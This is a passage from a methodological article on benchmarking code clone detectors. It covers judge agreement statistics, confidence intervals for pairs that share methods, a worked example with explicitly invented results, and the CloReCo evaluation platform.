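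Two judges should label every pair independently before they discuss any of them. Their disagreements show how clear the definition is, and a single judge's labels can't show this. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul agreed on 364 of 406 pairs, or 89.7%. Cohen's kappa, at 0.48, makes this look moderate, but another common measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.87, usually considered almost perfect. Both are calculated as

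(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

but kappa puts chance agreement at 80% here and AC1 puts it at about 19%. The revised study relies on AC1, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all pairs get the same label.

The raw counts are more informative than either coefficient. At least one judge accepted 65 of the pairs as clones, but both judges accepted only 23 of those. They agreed much more often on which pairs were not clones than on which were. An audit should therefore publish each judge's original labels as well as the final ones, so that readers can recalculate the error rate with every disputed pair counted as a clone.

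An audit of this size is feasible. Higo's three judges each spent between 33 and 45 hours on 2,194 pairs, or roughly a minute per pair. At that rate, 385 pairs would take each judge six to eight hours. Production methods probably take longer to read. Mehrotra's figure for pairs from Apache projects was about four minutes each, so 385 pairs would take 23 to 27 hours.

### Pairs that share a method

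A test with thousands of pairs can contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose a test uses 100 methods and all 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of them. Each method appears in 99 pairs. Suppose also that the detector has a 5% chance of misreading any given method, and that it mislabels every pair containing a misread one. If it misreads five methods, it mislabels

4,950 − (95 × 94 / 2) = 485 pairs

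which is an error rate of 9.8%. The usual formula treats the pairs as 4,950 independent observations and gives a margin of 0.8 points either way.

That margin is far too small, because the result depends on how many of the 100 methods the detector misreads. In about 95% of other samples of 100 methods, it would misread between 2 and 10, giving an error rate between 4.0% and 19.1%.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, analyse the same problem in face verification, where one photograph appears in many comparisons. They write that their findings apply to all one-to-one matching tasks. In their formula, the variance of the error rate for n items is

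2V / (n(n − 1)) + 4(n − 2)C / (n(n − 1))

V is the variance of the error on a single pair, and C is the covariance between the errors on two pairs that share an item. The first term is the usual formula. The second is zero only if the errors on pairs that share an item are uncorrelated. In the example, V is 0.088 and C is 0.043, so the second term is about 95 times the first. The margin of error is therefore 8 points instead of 0.8, and the 4,950 pairs give about as much precision as 51 independent ones.

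Resampling methods instead of pairs gives a more honest interval without any need to estimate V and C:

1. Draw 100 methods at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
2. Recompute the score on all the pairs among the drawn methods.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

If resampling draws a method twice, the method would form a pair with itself. Any detector gets such a pair right, so the average score is used in place of that pair's score. Fogliato and colleagues advise against keeping every original pair that contains a drawn method, because they show that this makes confidence intervals for false matches too narrow. Resampling works badly when errors are very rare, as with a false-positive rate near 1 in 1,000. For those cases they recommend a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, with its variance adjusted for methods that appear in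 several pairs.

The unit to resample depends on the claim. For a claim about new tasks, researchers should resample whole functionalities or contest problems, with all of their methods. Solutions to one problem resemble each other, so a detector may handle all of them well or all of them badly. With only ten or so functionalities, the confidence interval will be wide and rather unreliable, but a narrow one would be misleading.

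Shared methods matter a great deal on the CodeXGLUE test set because its 415,416 pairs seem to come from only 912 methods. A difference of 0.01 in F1 between two models there may be due to chance. A researcher can check by computing the difference in every draw and seeing whether its interval includes zero. FEMPD avoids this problem because Higo kept a candidate pair only if neither of its methods was already in the set, which cut 13,710 candidates to 2,194. Heinze's version of SeSaMe has 1,217 methods in 612 pairs, so hardly any repeat.

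### One detector from start to finish

The following example applies the whole procedure to an imaginary detector, with invented results. A team has trained the detector on BigCloneBench and got an F1 of 0.95 on the same benchmark.

The team defines a clone as two methods with the same main purpose. This definition rules out FEMPD as a main test and leaves SemanticCloneBench, contest solutions from CodeNet, and SeSaMe. Two judges check samples of clones and non-clones from each and find that about 4% of the labels are wrong. The team accepts this error rate and reports it. The team also searches for duplicates and deletes 60 training methods that also occur in the test sets.

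The team then retrains the detector with some functionalities set aside for validation. On a balanced set of pairs from those functionalities, F1 is 0.80, which is 15 points lower than before, even though the pairs still come from BigCloneBench. The team uses these pairs to choose the threshold, then keeps it fixed when running the detector on the three held-out benchmarks.

| | SemanticCloneBench | CodeNet | SeSaMe |
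|---|---|---|---|
| Clones / non-clones | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 66 / 546 |
| Clones found | 700 | 300 | 35 |
| Non-clones flagged | 200 | 10 | 44 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.30 (0.23–0.37) | 0.53 (0.41–0.65) |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| F1, always-clone baseline | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
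| F1 with names abstracted | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| AUC, conventional detector | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The detector's F1 is similarly low on CodeNet and SeSaMe, but the other rows show different reasons for this. On CodeNet, the detector ranks pairs very well, and a better threshold would raise F1 from 0.46 to 0.82. On SeSaMe, the threshold is already about right, and F1 is low mainly because clones are rare, though it is still more than twice the always-clone baseline.

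The team may claim the following:

- On Java answers from Stack Overflow, the detector finds about 70% of the clones and wrongly flags about 20% of unrelated pairs, with no labels from that benchmark. It partly relies on names, since F1 drops by 10 points without them.
- On contest solutions, it ranks pairs well but misses most clones at its original threshold. Users would need some labelled pairs to set a new one.
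- On production code, it finds somewhere between two fifths and two thirds of the clones. A conventional detector ranks these pairs better, provided that the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The paper should not present 0.95 as the accuracy to expect on new code, or claim that its detector beats conventional ones in general. There is no evidence that the detector can tell equivalent methods from nearly equivalent ones, because it was not tested on FEMPD. The results also do not show that it is ready to search a whole project, where clones are much rarer and precision would be far lower. The average F1 over the three benchmarks, 0.56, would hide nearly all of this.

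### What existing platforms support

No existing platform runs the whole procedure. The closest is CloReCo (Burock, Amme and colleagues, 2025), which packages each detector and each benchmark in its own software container, with everything it needs to run, so that different groups can repeat a test under the same conditions. Such packaging is needed because, as the workshop paper *Executable but Not Reproducible?* notes, little is known about whether published clone detectors still run.

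CloReCo comes with four benchmarks (BigCloneBench, Google Code Jam, GPTCloneBench and CodeNet) and six detectors, including NiCad, NIL and StoneDetector, which makes it convenient for steps 5 and 8. But it does not include SemanticCloneBench, FEMPD or SeSaMe, or CodeBERT and the other neural models in Heinze's study. Users can add their own, though a new detector needs a link to its code, a script that runs it and a configuration file.

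CloReCo does not yet check for biased training data, class imbalance or unreliable labels. Burock and colleagues list these harder checks as future work, and their sample results include only recall, which a detector can raise by flagging more pairs. Heinze, who helped to build CloReCo, plans to add his zero-shot experiments to it and has already published all five of his datasets.

*Learning Spectral Representations of Code through Latent Graph Learning* (August 2026) describes a balanced test set, built from CodeNet, that helps with languages other than Java. It has 5,000 clone pairs and 5,000 non-clone pairs for each of ten combinations of Python, Java, C++ and C#. The solutions vary in author, date and length, which should make the clones more diverse. However, every non-clone pair still consists of solutions to different problems, so the set probably shares the main weakness of other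 contest data.
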